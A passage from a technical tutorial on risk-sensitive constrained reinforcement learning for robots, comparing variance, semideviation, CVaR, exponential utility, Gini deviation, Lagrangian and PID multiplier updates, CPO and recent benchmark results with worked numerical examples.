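Taking the square root solves this. Wang and Chapman (2021), in *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, report that the mean plus a weight times the semideviation is coherent for weights from 0 to 1. With a weight of 1, the gamble scores 10 − 7.1 = 2.9. The square root alone is not enough, though, because the ordinary standard deviation still penalises costs below the mean. Suppose a robot has a cost of 20 in 99 per cent of episodes and 0 in the rest. Its mean plus one standard deviation is 21.8, which is higher than the 20 of a robot that has a cost of 20 in every episode.

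Another solution is to measure how far the cost exceeds a fixed target, rather than the policy's own mean. The table applies these measures to the five policies, using the budget of 25 as the target.

| Policy | Semivariance | Mean plus semideviation | Mean excess over 25 | Mean squared excess over 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 810 | 38.5 | 7.5 | 562.5 |
| B | 882 | 39.7 | 2.8 | 795.2 |
| C | 50 | 17.1 | 0 | 0 |
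| D | 0 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 40 | 15 | 225 |

Semivariance alone is still zero for E. Policies C and D meet a limit of 25 on the mean plus semideviation, as they do the CVaR limit, but A and B have almost equal values on this measure. The two excess measures also distinguish C and D from the other policies. They differ on A and B because squaring gives more weight to B's one large overrun.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires use the plain excess over the budget as their risk-sensitive constraint. Setting the trial threshold ν to 25 in the CVaR formula shows that the CVaR is at most 25 plus the mean excess divided by α. A policy with no excess therefore has a CVaR of at most 25 at every level. But with even a small excess, the bound weakens quickly as α shrinks. B has a mean excess of only 2.8 steps, but its CVaR at α = 0.01 is 307.

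### When variance is a good measure

If the episode cost has a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, its mean and variance determine every other feature, including the tail. With σ for the standard deviation, the CVaR is then

E[C] + 1.755σ at α = 0.1

E[C] + 2.665σ at α = 0.01

For a robot with normally distributed costs and a mean cost of 10, a CVaR limit of 25 at α = 0.1 is equivalent to a variance cap of about 73. Monotonicity is not a problem either, because one normal distribution can be better than another at every percentile only if their variances are equal, in which case the one with the lower mean cost is better. Variance is therefore a good measure here, and the designer can use whichever limit is easiest to train with.

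The return or cost tends to be nearly normal when it is the sum of many small, nearly independent contributions, such as brief contacts with hazards all over the floor. It is far from normal when one event, such as a robot getting stuck, largely determines the total. For policy A, the normal formulas give CVaRs of about 63 and 90 at the two levels, but both true values are 100. For policy B, they give almost the same estimates, but the true values are 37 and 307. The error is largest for the rare disaster, the case a designer would most want to know about. Even when the distribution isn't normal, the mean and variance give an upper bound on the tail, though it is often loose.

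Variance also suits tasks in which a deviation in either direction does harm. Wang and Chapman suggest penalising the variance of a self-driving car's distance from its intended path during ordinary driving. They reject the measure for flood control because water above the average level does far more harm than water below it. Delivery robots also benefit from consistent timing, since a robot that arrives ten minutes early may block a corridor until someone can unload it. A variance limit doesn't restrict the average delay, which still needs its own limit.

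Another reason to keep variance in finance is that investors are already familiar with it. They quote the standard deviation of an asset's yearly return in per cent and call it volatility. If its returns were normally distributed, an asset with a mean return of 6 per cent and a volatility of 15 per cent would lose about 20 per cent on average in its worst tenth of years. Maccheroni and colleagues attribute the success of the mean-variance approach to its clear meaning and easy mathematics. But familiarity does not answer the objections to variance. *Monetary Measures of Risk* (2018) says that weighing gains and losses symmetrically is not a desirable property even for a financial risk measure. The familiarity also does not carry over to robots, since few designers have a feel for the standard deviation of hazard steps.

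### Exponential utility

Exponential utility, also called entropic risk, is a close relative of the mean-variance objective. For a cost it is

(1/β) · log E[exp(βC)] ≈ E[C] + (β/2) · Var(C)

where a positive β means aversion to risk. The approximation holds when β is small and is exact for a normal distribution. Because the exponential grows so fast, high costs dominate the average inside the logarithm.

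Unlike the mean-variance objective, exponential utility is monotone. The version for rewards that corresponds to a variance weight of 0.2 values the 0-or-20 gamble at about 1.7, while the mean-variance formula gives −10. At β = 0.01, exponential utility also gives different values for A (15.9) and B (24.5), while the mean-variance approximation gives about 14.5 for both. The approximation is therefore least accurate for distributions with rare, large costs, which exponential utility penalises much more heavily.

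Exponential utility is attractive mainly because it is easier to optimise. The best action depends only on the current state and the time left, whereas for CVaR or mean-variance it can also depend on what happened earlier in the episode. Wang and Chapman report that in their earlier simulation of a stormwater system, the computation took 10 minutes for exponential utility and 136 hours for CVaR, on the same 30 cores and with code they had not tuned for speed. Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh agree that learning algorithms for exponential utility are much easier to design than their own variance-constrained ones.

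β is hard to choose. In CVaR, α is a share of episodes, but β has no such direct meaning, and its effect depends on the unit of cost because exponential utility lacks positive homogeneity. The exponential also causes numerical problems. With β = 1, an episode spent entirely in hazards requires evaluating e¹⁰⁰⁰, which is too large for the usual number format. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (Granados and Pacheco, 2026) shows such problems on a simple pole-balancing task with rewards. When a critic learned the exponential directly, its estimates and gradients nearly vanished for negative β and exploded for positive β, and the method found the best policy for only one of the four values tried. Learning the logarithm instead, with rescaled and clipped gradients, worked for all four.

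## Enforcing an expected-cost limit

The usual way to enforce an expected-cost limit is with the multiplier, the adjustable penalty described earlier. Most methods for variance and CVaR limits modify this procedure.

### The dual update

The method combines the return and the constraint in a single objective, the Lagrangian:

L(policy, λ) = E[G] − λ(E[C] − d)

The policy changes to make L larger, and the multiplier λ changes to make it smaller. When the policy is over budget, raising λ lowers L. When it is under budget, lowering λ does. A small step in the right direction is the dual update:

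λ ← max(0, λ + step × (mean cost − d))

The maximum with zero stops λ from becoming negative, which would pay the robot for driving through hazards.

While λ is fixed, the term λd is constant and does not affect which policy is best. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) point out in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that finding the best policy is then an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a reward of r − λc at each step, so any standard algorithm can work on it.

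Suppose the budget is 25, the step is 0.001 and λ is currently 0.10. One round of training goes as follows:

1. The robot runs 20 episodes with its current policy. Their mean cost is 35.
2. The algorithm updates the reward critic and the cost critic.
3. For every action taken, it estimates two advantages, which are the extra future reward and the extra future cost compared with the policy's average from that state. It then computes the reward advantage minus 0.10 times the cost advantage.
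4. It makes actions with a positive result more likely, in several small updates, and stops if the policy has moved too far from the one that collected the data.
5. It sets λ to 0.10 + 0.001 × (35 − 25) = 0.11 and starts again with fresh episodes.

PPO-Lag, a standard baseline, is this loop with the popular policy gradient algorithm PPO in steps 3 and 4.

The mean in step 5 can be very noisy. If episode costs have a standard deviation of 53, like those of the earlier robot with costs of 5, 60 and 240, the mean of 20 episodes has a standard error of about 12. A policy that is exactly on budget could easily produce a measured mean of 35. A small step size averages out this noise over many rounds, but it also makes the multiplier adjust slowly.

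### A fast and a slow policy

Suppose the robot has only two ways to drive. The fast policy has a mean return of 10 and a mean cost of 50, and the slow policy has a return of 4 and a cost of 0. With a budget of 25, their values of L are

fast: 10 − λ(50 − 25) = 10 − 25λ

slow: 4 − λ(0 − 25) = 4 + 25λ

The fast policy has the higher L when λ is below 0.12, and the slow policy does when λ is above 0.12. At λ = 0.12, both have an L of 7.

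A policy within the budget has an L at least as high as its return, so for any λ, the highest L that a policy can reach is an upper bound on the best return within the budget. The multiplier method aims for the lowest of these bounds, called the dual value, which is 7 here. The duality gap is the difference between the dual value and the best return within the budget.

If the robot had to use the same policy in every episode, only the slow one would meet the budget, so the best return would be 4 and the gap would be 3. But if it uses each policy in half its episodes, its mean return is 7 and its mean cost is 25, so the gap is zero.

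Paternain and colleagues prove that this holds for expected-cost problems in general. Mean return and mean cost are both linear in the occupancy measure, so averaging two occupancy measures also averages their returns and costs. The average is the occupancy measure of a policy that chooses its actions at random in suitable proportions. In the example, the best return for a budget d between 0 and 50 is therefore 4 + 0.12d. The right multiplier is the slope of this line, 0.12, which is the return the robot gains from one more permitted hazard step. Without mixing, the best return would stay at 4 for every budget below 50 and then jump to 10, which no single multiplier can describe.

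The proof assumes that rewards and costs are bounded and that at least one policy has an expected cost strictly below the limit (Slater's condition). It does not apply to variance constraints, because variance isn't linear in the occupancy measure.

### Why the right multiplier is not enough

Even when the gap is zero and the multiplier method therefore targets the right value, training with λ = 0.12 can produce the wrong policy. At that λ, the fast policy, the slow policy and every mixture of them are equally good, so an ordinary algorithm may return any of them, including one with twice the permitted cost. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) discuss this problem, the "scalarization fallacy", in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*. In their two-state example, the only optimal policy takes the risky action with probability 1/3. Standard methods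 for a fixed penalty usually look for a deterministic policy, so they would take the risky action either always or never.

The dual update doesn't necessarily solve this either. Suppose λ starts at 0.10 and the algorithm finds the exact best policy for each λ. It picks the fast policy, measures a cost of 50 and raises λ to 0.125. It then picks the slow policy, measures a cost of 0 and lowers λ back to 0.10. The average cost over all rounds is 25, but neither policy costs 25. Ding and colleagues object that many convergence proofs cover only such averages and so conceal the swings. A designer who deploys the last policy could get either the fast one or the slow one.

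One remedy is to save the policies from many rounds and draw one at random for each episode. Ding and colleagues instead change the updates so that the latest policy converges. Their first method adds a bonus for randomness in the choice of actions, which favours mixtures when several policies are otherwise tied, and a term that damps the multiplier. The number of updates required to reach an error of ε grows roughly as 1/ε⁶. With their second method, which uses optimistic gradients, this number grows only as the square of log(1/ε), although the constant depends on the problem. With a slightly stricter cost limit, both methods can also guarantee that the final policy satisfies the original limit.

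### What neural networks change

The zero-gap proof allows every possible policy, while a neural network of a given size can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues show that the loss is small if the network can come close to any policy. Suppose that, in every state, it can match the desired action probabilities with a total absolute error of at most ε. If rewards and costs per step are at most 1, the dual value then falls short of the true optimum by at most

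(1 + λ) · ε/(1 − γ)

where λ is the right multiplier for a slightly stricter budget. With λ = 0.12, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 1.12, compared with a largest possible discounted return of 100.

However, Paternain and colleagues concede that most networks used in practice don't meet this condition. These networks output only the mean of a bell curve over actions, and sometimes its variance. If the best policy is to pass a hazard straight ahead on the left or right with equal probability, a single bell curve can't represent it. A curve centred between the two directions would often send the robot into the hazard.

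The training algorithm must also come close to the best policy for each λ, and policy gradient may settle on a much worse one. Paternain and colleagues tested their theory on a grid with a short unsafe bridge and a longer safe one, where the agent had to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99 per cent probability. When they computed the best route exactly for each λ, the gap effectively vanished. When they took a single policy gradient step per update instead, the gap shrank more slowly and only to near zero. When they merged neighbouring squares, so that the policy had to treat them alike, the gap grew, and with very coarse merging the agent never learned to reach the goal.

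### Lag and overshoot

In practice the policy changes gradually, but its cost still tends to swing around the limit because the multiplier responds late. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) explain in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that the dual update adds up past violations, which engineers call integral control. The multiplier keeps rising while the cost is over the limit, so it peaks when the cost gets back to the limit. By then it is often higher than necessary, and the cost keeps falling. The multiplier comes down only while the cost is under the limit, and by the time it is low enough, the robot is already heading back over.

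Their correction, PID control, is standard in engineering. It adds a proportional term, which depends on the current violation, and a derivative term, which depends on how fast the cost is changing:

λ = max(0, a × sum of all excesses so far + b × current excess + c × latest change in the excess)

The excess is the mean cost minus the budget. The table shows the effect of the proportional term on the same four mean costs, with a = 0.001, b = 0.002 and c = 0.

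| Mean cost | Excess over 25 | Basic multiplier | With proportional term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 35 | 0.035 | 0.105 |
| 45 | 20 | 0.055 | 0.095 |
| 30 | 5 | 0.060 | 0.070 |
| 25 | 0 | 0.060 | 0.060 |

The basic multiplier is weakest when the violation is largest. The proportional term makes the penalty strong immediately and weakens it as the cost approaches the budget. In real training, the stronger early penalty would also bring the cost down sooner, so the sum would grow less and the overshoot would be smaller. The derivative term raises the penalty when the cost starts to climb, even before it reaches the budget, but Stooke and colleagues warn that it can cause instability.

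The analysis compares the basic method to an oscillating spring and the proportional term to added friction. The proportional term doesn't change where the system settles, because the excess cost is zero there. In a button-pressing task with a four-legged robot and a cost limit of 200, the basic method's cost oscillated throughout training, while PID damped the oscillations and greatly reduced the violations.

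### Constrained Policy Optimization

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) does not wait for a multiplier to build up. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, predict the cost of a new policy before adopting it and look only at policies whose predicted cost is within the budget. The prediction uses data from the old policy:

predicted cost = old cost + (1/(1 − γ)) · E[cost advantage]

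The costs here are discounted. The main approximation is that the expectation takes its states from the old policy and its actions from the new one, although the new policy also visits new states. For example, a robot that turns slightly earlier may reach hazards that it never met under the old policy. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* explains that the prediction has the correct value and slope at the old policy, so it is accurate for small policy changes.

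CPO therefore limits each change with a trust region. The average KL divergence between the new and old policies, a measure of how different their action probabilities are, must be at most δ. Within that region, CPO looks for the policy with the highest predicted return among those whose predicted cost is at most d. The practical version replaces the return and the cost with linear approximations and the KL divergence with a quadratic one, according to *TRC* (2023), which adapts the approach to CVaR.

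If an update solves the original problem exactly, the true discounted cost of the new policy is at most

d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest absolute average cost advantage of the new policy's actions in any state. The excess does not build up from one update to the next, because the bound always starts from d. But it is very loose when γ is close to 1. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the permitted violation is 140, although a discounted hazard cost can't exceed 100 in the first place. To keep the violation below 2.5, δ would have to be about 0.000003, and training would hardly move.

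The bound also assumes exact advantages, but the algorithm estimates them from a limited number of episodes. It doesn't account for errors in the linear and quadratic approximations, and it depends on ε, a maximum over all states that can't be measured from samples. It also requires that some policy inside the trust region keeps the predicted cost within the limit, which may not be true if the old policy is far over the limit. Achiam and colleagues present CPO as a practical approximation to a stricter update that guarantees the constraint in theory but takes steps too small to be useful. According to Stooke and colleagues, simple Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better in the Safety Gym experiments by Ray and colleagues.

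### How recent methods compare

Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) propose another cure for the lag in *CSPO*. While the policy is over budget, their method adds an extra penalty to the multiplier:

effective multiplier = λ + α × excess / (slope of the cost)²

Here α is a tuning constant, not the tail share of CVaR, and the slope measures how strongly the expected cost responds to changes in the policy's parameters. The extra penalty works like a proportional term that is stronger when the slope is small and weaker when it is large, to avoid overshooting.

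The experiments compared 12 methods on nine tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and five training runs each. The table gives return and cost near the end of training for five of the methods. C-TRPO is a 2025 variant of CPO that reshapes the trust region so that it contains only safe policies. Point and Car are wheeled robots that avoid hazards, and Ant and HalfCheetah are walking robots that incur a cost for moving too fast.

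| Task (return / cost) | CSPO | PPO-Lag | PID | CPO | C-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 23.8 / 23.7 | 21.8 / 22.0 | 6.4 / 25.1 | 22.6 / 26.9 | 19.3 / 24.8 |
| CarGoal | 27.1 / 24.0 | 27.7 / 26.8 | 6.2 / 24.6 | 26.7 / 27.4 | 23.1 / 28.3 |
| PointButton | 10.2 / 24.4 | 9.1 / 24.1 | 1.4 / 24.0 | 7.0 / 25.0 | 6.5 / 28.9 |
| Ant | 3,232 / 24.5 | 3,134 / 24.3 | 3,190 / 25.3 | 3,056 / 19.6 | 3,043 / 18.0 |
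| HalfCheetah | 2,008 / 15.5 | 1,841 / 24.6 | 2,798 / 24.2 | not given | 2,749 / 15.3 |

CSPO met the cost budget in all nine tasks, which few of the other methods did. Its lead in return is less certain. On PointGoal, its confidence interval overlaps with PPO-Lag's, and on HalfCheetah, several older methods achieved much higher returns within the budget. Belouadah and colleagues also chose α separately for the wheeled and walking robots.

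Liu, Zhang and Cong (*SGPC*, 2026) work with off-policy algorithms, which need fewer new episodes because they reuse experience from earlier policies. They attribute part of the oscillation to the multiplier falling once the policy is within the cost limit. When the cost critic predicts a violation, their method tries small random changes to the action and trains the policy towards one with a lower predicted cost. This guidance has its own multiplier, which never falls.

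On PointGoal with a budget of 25, one version of SGPC had a return of 25.6 and a cost of 12.6, about half the budget. CVPO, an earlier off-policy method, had a return of 26.8 and a cost of 24.9. The goal of the constrained problem is the highest return within the budget, so CVPO did better, although Liu and colleagues treat SGPC's lower cost as the better result. The evidence for SGPC is stronger on some of the walking tasks, such as SafeWalker2d, where it had both the highest returns and the lowest costs.

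The two comparisons disagree sharply about the older methods. On PointGoal, PID had a return of 6.4 in Belouadah and colleagues' experiments and about 24 to 26 in Liu and colleagues', which paired it with off-policy algorithms. CPO had a return of 22.6 in the first set of experiments but 7.1 in the second, probably because Liu and colleagues stopped it after three million steps, when it was still improving on several tasks. Both teams also tested their own method against the rest. Neither ranking alone is enough to choose a method, and any comparison a designer runs should at least include a well-tuned PPO-Lag or PID.

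### An average over episodes

When the fast and slow policies each run in half the episodes, the robot's average cost meets the limit of 25 exactly, but half the episodes cost 50. The costs of trained policies also vary widely between episodes. On PointGoal, CVPO had a mean cost of 24.9 and a standard deviation of 25.3 over 500 test episodes.

Limiting the mean cost also limits how common very bad episodes can be. Costs are never negative, so with a mean of 25, at most one episode in ten can cost 250 or more. A stricter budget makes bad episodes rarer, but each one may still cost as much. If the designer halves the budget to 12.5, the robot can still drive fast in a quarter of its episodes, each of which still costs 50, and its mean return is then 5.5.

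## Estimating the variance and its gradient

To enforce an expected-cost limit, the dual update needs only the mean episode cost of each batch. For a variance cap, the dual update uses the variance instead, but the algorithm also needs the gradient of the variance to change the policy so that the variance falls. The variance and its gradient are harder to estimate than the mean and its gradient. The formulas below use the return G, but they also work for the undiscounted episode cost if c replaces r and γ is 1.

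### A recursion for the second moment

A critic can learn the mean return V(s) from a state s because it obeys a simple rule, V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)], where s′ is the next state. The variance is the second moment minus the squared mean, so a similar rule for the second moment, U(s) = E[G²], would be enough to find it. If G′ is the return from the next state onwards, then G = r + γG′, and squaring gives

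G² = r² + 2γrG′ + γ²G′²

Taking the average of both sides gives the recursion

U(s) = E[r² + 2γr·V(s′) + γ²U(s′)]

Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh derive it from Sobel's recursion for the variance.

An undiscounted process that gives a reward of 1 per step and continues with probability ½ provides a check. Its mean return satisfies V = 1 + V/2, so V = 2. Its second moment satisfies U = 1 + 2 × ½ × 2 + U/2 = 3 + U/2, so U = 6. The variance is 6 − 2² = 2, which agrees with the textbook formula for the variance of the number of fair coin tosses until the first head.

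The recursion gives the variance of a fixed policy's return, but choosing actions to minimise the variance in each state doesn't always minimise the overall variance. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot to room X or room Y. In X its return is always 10. In Y it can take a sure 0 or a gamble that pays 5 or 15 with equal probability. If the robot minimises the variance in each room, it takes the sure 0, and the overall variance is 25. With the gamble, the overall variance would be only 12.5, because the average return in Y would match the return in X.

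Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved in 2011 that the general mean-variance problem is NP-hard, so a fast method that always finds the best policy is unlikely to exist. Most algorithms instead follow the gradient until no small change to the policy helps.

### The gradient of the variance

Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor derived a policy gradient for the variance in *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria* (2012). The probability of an episode is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. Only the action probabilities depend on the parameters θ, so the gradient of an episode's probability is that probability multiplied by

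ω = Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where π is the policy. This ω, the score of the episode, is the direction in which θ would have to move to make the episode more likely. It follows that ∇E[G] = E[Gω] and ∇E[G²] = E[G²ω], and the chain rule then gives

∇Var(G) = E[G²ω] − 2·E[G]·E[Gω]

Suppose a robot takes a shortcut with probability p and earns 1, and otherwise earns 0. The variance of its return is p(1 − p), whose slope with respect to p is 1 − 2p. The score is 1/p when the robot takes the shortcut, so E[Gω] and E[G²ω] are both p × 1/p = 1, and the formula gives the same slope. At p = 0.1 the slope is 0.8, so taking the shortcut less often reduces the variance.

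### Double sampling

The last term of the gradient is a product of two expectations. If an algorithm estimates both from the same batch of n episodes, it multiplies some returns by scores from the same episode, and the result is biased. On average, the estimated gradient is

(1 − 2/n)·E[G²ω] − 2(1 − 1/n)·E[G]·E[Gω]

In the shortcut example at p = 0.1, this comes to 0.76 for batches of 50 episodes and 0.62 for batches of 10, compared with the true 0.8. For a single episode it is −1, which has the wrong sign, so an agent trying to reduce its variance would take the shortcut more often.

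Using a separate batch for each expectation, known as double sampling, removes the bias. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2023) do this in *An Alternative to Variance* by splitting each batch in half. They reject an earlier claim that double sampling requires a simulator that can draw several next states from the same state, because an agent that can run several episodes already has independent samples.

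Splitting the batch means that each estimate uses only half the data. A better estimate compares each episode with the mean of all the others:

∇Var(G) ≈ average over i of (Gᵢ − mean of the other returns)² · ωᵢ

Expanding the square gives three terms. The first is Gᵢ²ωᵢ, the second is the product with its two factors now taken from different episodes, and the third has mean zero because E[ω] = 0. The estimate is therefore unbiased, and it uses every episode. It is also less noisy when returns are large but similar. For returns of about 1,000 that vary by 10, it multiplies the scores by numbers near 100 instead of 1,000,000. *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses this leave-one-out idea for several other measures but still splits the batch for the variance.

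Tamar and colleagues avoid double sampling by using two timescales. Their algorithm updates running estimates of the mean and variance quickly, and changes the policy slowly after every episode. With a running mean J, the gradient estimate from one episode is (G² − 2JG)ω, which is correct on average when J equals the true mean. J is usually close to the true mean because the policy changes little while J is updated. If the policy changes too fast, J is closer to the mean for an older policy, and the gradient estimate is biased again. Other methods replace the squared mean with an auxiliary variable that the algorithm optimises alongside the policy.

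### Two critics and a perturbed policy

The gradient formulas so far need complete episodes. Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh consider a discounted process that never ends, and they train two critics, one for V and one for U. After every step, each critic moves its estimate a little in the direction of its error:

error in V = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

error in U = r² + 2γr·V(s′) + γ²U(s′) − U(s)

In the coin-tossing process, once both critics are correct, the error in V is 1 or −1 and the error in U is 5 or −5. Both errors average zero, but the second-moment critic learns from much noisier signals. It also depends on the first critic, because the error in U includes V.

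Subtracting V² from U can magnify small estimation errors. If the mean return is 100 and the standard deviation is 5, the second moment is 10,025 and the variance is 25. An error of 1 per cent in U is about 100, four times the variance, so the estimated variance could be negative.

The two critics do not directly give a usable gradient. The recursion for U contains V(s′), so the gradient of U contains the gradient of V at every state the agent might reach, and estimating all of these separately is impractical. The two gradients also weight states differently, U's by powers of γ² and V's by powers of γ.

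Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh solve this with simultaneous perturbation. The algorithm picks a random sign, +1 or −1, for each parameter, moves every parameter by a small amount h in the direction of its sign, and runs both the original policy and the perturbed one. For parameter i, the estimated slope is

(U of perturbed policy − U of current policy) / (h × sign of parameter i)

and the same runs give the slope of V. Changes in the other parameters add noise, but their random signs make it cancel out on average. Each update evaluates only two policies, whereas moving 10,000 parameters up and down one at a time would require 20,000 evaluations. If h is very small, however, dividing by it magnifies the critics' errors, and if h is large, the result is no longer the slope at the current policy.

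The method also learns the multiplier, so it uses three timescales. The critics learn fastest, then the policy, then the multiplier, so the slower parts stay nearly fixed while the faster ones adjust. Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh prove that the method converges to a policy that meets the variance cap, though it may be only locally optimal. They do not prove how long this takes.

### How slowly the method converges

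Sangadi, Prashanth L.A. and Jagannathan (2025), in *A Finite-Sample Analysis of an Actor-Critic Algorithm for Mean-Variance Optimization*, bound the convergence rate of a version with a fixed multiplier. They average each critic's parameters over the later part of its run and show that the mean squared error falls at least as fast as 1/t after t critic updates. How small the step size must be depends on properties of the process that a designer rarely knows. The term linking the two critics causes this dependence; for an ordinary critic of the mean, averaging alone can remove it. Adding a small penalty on large critic parameters gives the same rate with a step size that can be chosen without knowing these properties.

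For the policy, Sangadi and colleagues bound the gradient that remains after n updates, which would be zero at a local optimum. The bound shrinks as 1/n^(1/4) if each critic run also has length n. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as many policy updates, each with critic runs 16 times as long, or 256 times as many samples. For example, a training run with 1,000 updates uses 2 million samples, and halving its bound takes 512 million. They report that the total number of samples grows as 1/ε⁴ for an error of ε, but this seems to count only the policy updates. With critic runs of length n, the total grows as 1/ε⁸.

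Real training could be faster than this worst-case bound. It could also be slower, because the analysis assumes that the critics' samples are independent draws, not consecutive steps of one run, and that linear critics can represent both moments exactly. The formula of Tamar and colleagues uses scores and works for complete episodes, so Sangadi and colleagues' statement that the score-based gradient does not work for variance is too broad. The obstacle arises when a critic has to supply the future return.

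### How many episodes a variance estimate needs

Even without a critic, the sample variance of a batch can be very unreliable. Its relative standard error is approximately

√((κ − 1)/n)

where κ is the kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviation from the mean divided by the squared variance. A distribution with rare extreme values has a high kurtosis. The table applies the formula to a normal distribution and to policies A (a cost of 100 in 10 per cent of episodes) and B (a cost of 307 in 1 per cent).

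| Distribution | Kurtosis | Relative standard error, 100 episodes | Episodes for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 | 14% | 200 |
| Policy A | 8.1 | 27% | about 710 |
| Policy B | 98 | 98% | about 9,700 |

The true variances of A and B are nearly equal, but B needs almost 14 times as many episodes for the same accuracy.

A batch of 100 episodes from B contains no disaster with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 0.37, in which case every cost is 7 and the sample variance is 0. The batch contains exactly one disaster with probability 0.37, and the sample variance is then 900, close to the true 891. In the remaining 26 per cent of batches, those with two or more disasters, the sample variance is about 1,780 or more.

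Suppose the designer caps the variance at 500. B is well over the cap, but the multiplier falls after more than a third of the batches. The leave-one-out gradient is also zero in those batches, so the variance term does not change the policy. After a batch with several disasters, the corrections to the multiplier and the policy are both much too strong. A small step size averages out these errors over many batches, but the policy keeps changing and the disasters continue in the meantime.

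### Luo and colleagues' case against variance

Luo and colleagues (2023) argue that the squared return makes variance gradients unstable. Scaling down the rewards doesn't solve this, because it can change which policy is best, as it did for the 0-or-20 gamble.

They demonstrate the problem in a small maze. Every step before the goal has a reward of −1, except on one red square, where the reward is −15, −1 or 13 with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The average reward on the red square is also −1, so the shortest route, which crosses it, has the highest mean return. A slightly longer route avoids the square and has no variance. With a reward of 20 for reaching the goal, the split-batch variance gradient performed well. With a reward of 40, it performed worse, although the larger reward does not change the variance of a route that always reaches the goal. The two-timescale method of Tamar and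 colleagues never learned to reach the goal with either reward.

Part of this instability may come from using a formula that squares whole returns. The leave-one-out version squares only deviations from the mean, so a prize that the agent wins in every episode has no effect on it. But this version would not help much early in training, when the agent reaches the goal in only some episodes.

As an alternative, Luo and colleagues propose the Gini deviation. If G and G* are the returns of two independent episodes under the same policy, then

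Gini deviation = ½·E[|G − G*|]

Var(G) = ½·E[(G − G*)²]

Their gradients differ in the same way:

gradient of the Gini deviation = E[|G − G*|·ω]

gradient of the variance = E[(G − G*)²·ω]

An episode whose return is 300 away from all the others therefore has a weight of 300 in the Gini gradient and 90,000 in the variance gradient. Luo and colleagues derive their Gini gradient less directly, from the quantiles of the return. Their 2023 estimator was biased, and the 2025 paper replaces it with an unbiased one that compares each episode with all the others.

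Doubling every reward doubles both the mean and the Gini deviation, so a change of units does not alter the balance between them. The standard deviation is at least √3 times the Gini deviation. Both papers state this bound for the variance instead, where it can fail. For example, a return of 0 or 0.2 with equal probability has a variance of 0.01 and a Gini deviation of 0.05.

The mean minus the Gini deviation equals the expected value of the lower return from two independent episodes. A policy that does at least as well as another in every case can't have a lower expected value by this measure, so the objective is monotone for any weight on the Gini deviation up to 1. Above 1, monotonicity can fail, as it can for the mean-variance objective. Luo and colleagues used a weight of 1.2 in the maze experiments, at which an agent would refuse a free ticket with a 10 per cent chance of a prize.

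Another test of the Gini method used LunarLander, a simulated landing task, with random noise with a standard deviation of 90 added to the reward for landing on the right half of the ground. Three methods based on the variance of the return failed to learn a reasonable policy. The Gini method had about the same return as an ordinary policy gradient and landed on the left more often.

### Nine measures of spread

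The 2025 study compares nine measures, including the variance and the Gini deviation. The table gives their values for the episode costs of A and B, which both have a mean of 10. The one-sided measures count only high costs.

| Measure | Definition | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | mean squared distance from the mean | 900 | 891 |
| Standard deviation | square root of the variance | 30 | 29.8 |
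| Semivariance | the variance formula with only costs above the mean counted | 810 | 882 |
| Semideviation | square root of the semivariance | 28.5 | 29.7 |
| Gini deviation | half the mean distance between two episodes | 9 | 3.0 |
| Mean deviation | mean distance from the mean | 18 | 5.9 |
| Mean-median deviation | mean distance from the median | 10 | 3 |
| Inter-quantile range | distance from the 5th to the 95th percentile | 100 | 0 |
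| CVaR deviation | CVaR at α = 0.1 minus the mean | 90 | 27 |

Luo and colleagues tested these measures in the same kind of maze, with four types of noise on the red square: normal, uniform, heavy-tailed (Pareto) and a custom distribution with outliers. Each update used 50 episodes, and each experiment had ten training runs. The variance and the semivariance had by far the noisiest gradients and were hard to tune. The semivariance gradient already uses deviations from the mean, so centring the returns is not enough to remove the instability.

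The other seven measures all led the agent to the safe route, but not equally reliably. CVaR deviation, Gini deviation, mean deviation and semideviation were fairly stable under all four types of noise, and the agent learned slightly faster with CVaR deviation than with the rest. The standard deviation did worse when the noise was uniform or heavy-tailed. With the inter-quantile range, the agent learned slowly under the custom noise, because the outliers lay outside the range it measures.

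On LunarLander, with noise of standard deviation 100 and 30 episodes per update, the agent landed on the safe side more than 80 per cent of the time with the same four measures. The rate was somewhat lower with the inter-quantile range, and stayed below 60 per cent with the standard deviation and mean-median deviation.

A measure that is easy to train with may also be insensitive to rare disasters. B's Gini deviation is about a third of A's, and it is even lower than that of policy C, which has a Gini deviation of 5 and a cost that never exceeds 20. B would therefore satisfy a cap of 4 on the Gini deviation, while C would violate it. The semideviation looks like a better compromise, since it was among the stable measures and is still slightly higher for B than for A. CVaR deviation, like CVaR itself, is higher for B than for A only when α is small enough.

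These experiments do not show how well any of the measures works for a policy like B. In LunarLander, the noise affects every landing on the right, so a batch of 30 episodes usually reveals it. But 74 per cent of 30-episode batches from B contain no disaster, and all nine estimates are zero for those batches.

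## Turning a variance penalty into an ordinary reward

The variance gradient is hard to estimate because differentiating the squared mean gives a product of two expectations. A mean-variance surrogate removes the squared mean, so the agent maximises the expectation of an altered reward, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. The penalty weight λ is fixed throughout this section, unlike in Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh's method, which adjusts it to meet a variance cap.

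### Replacing the squared mean

Let X be a random reward with mean m. The mean-variance objective is

m − λVar(X) = m − λE[X²] + λm²

The first two terms on the right are plain expectations, so only λm² causes trouble. For any number y, the square (m − y)² is at least zero, and expanding it gives

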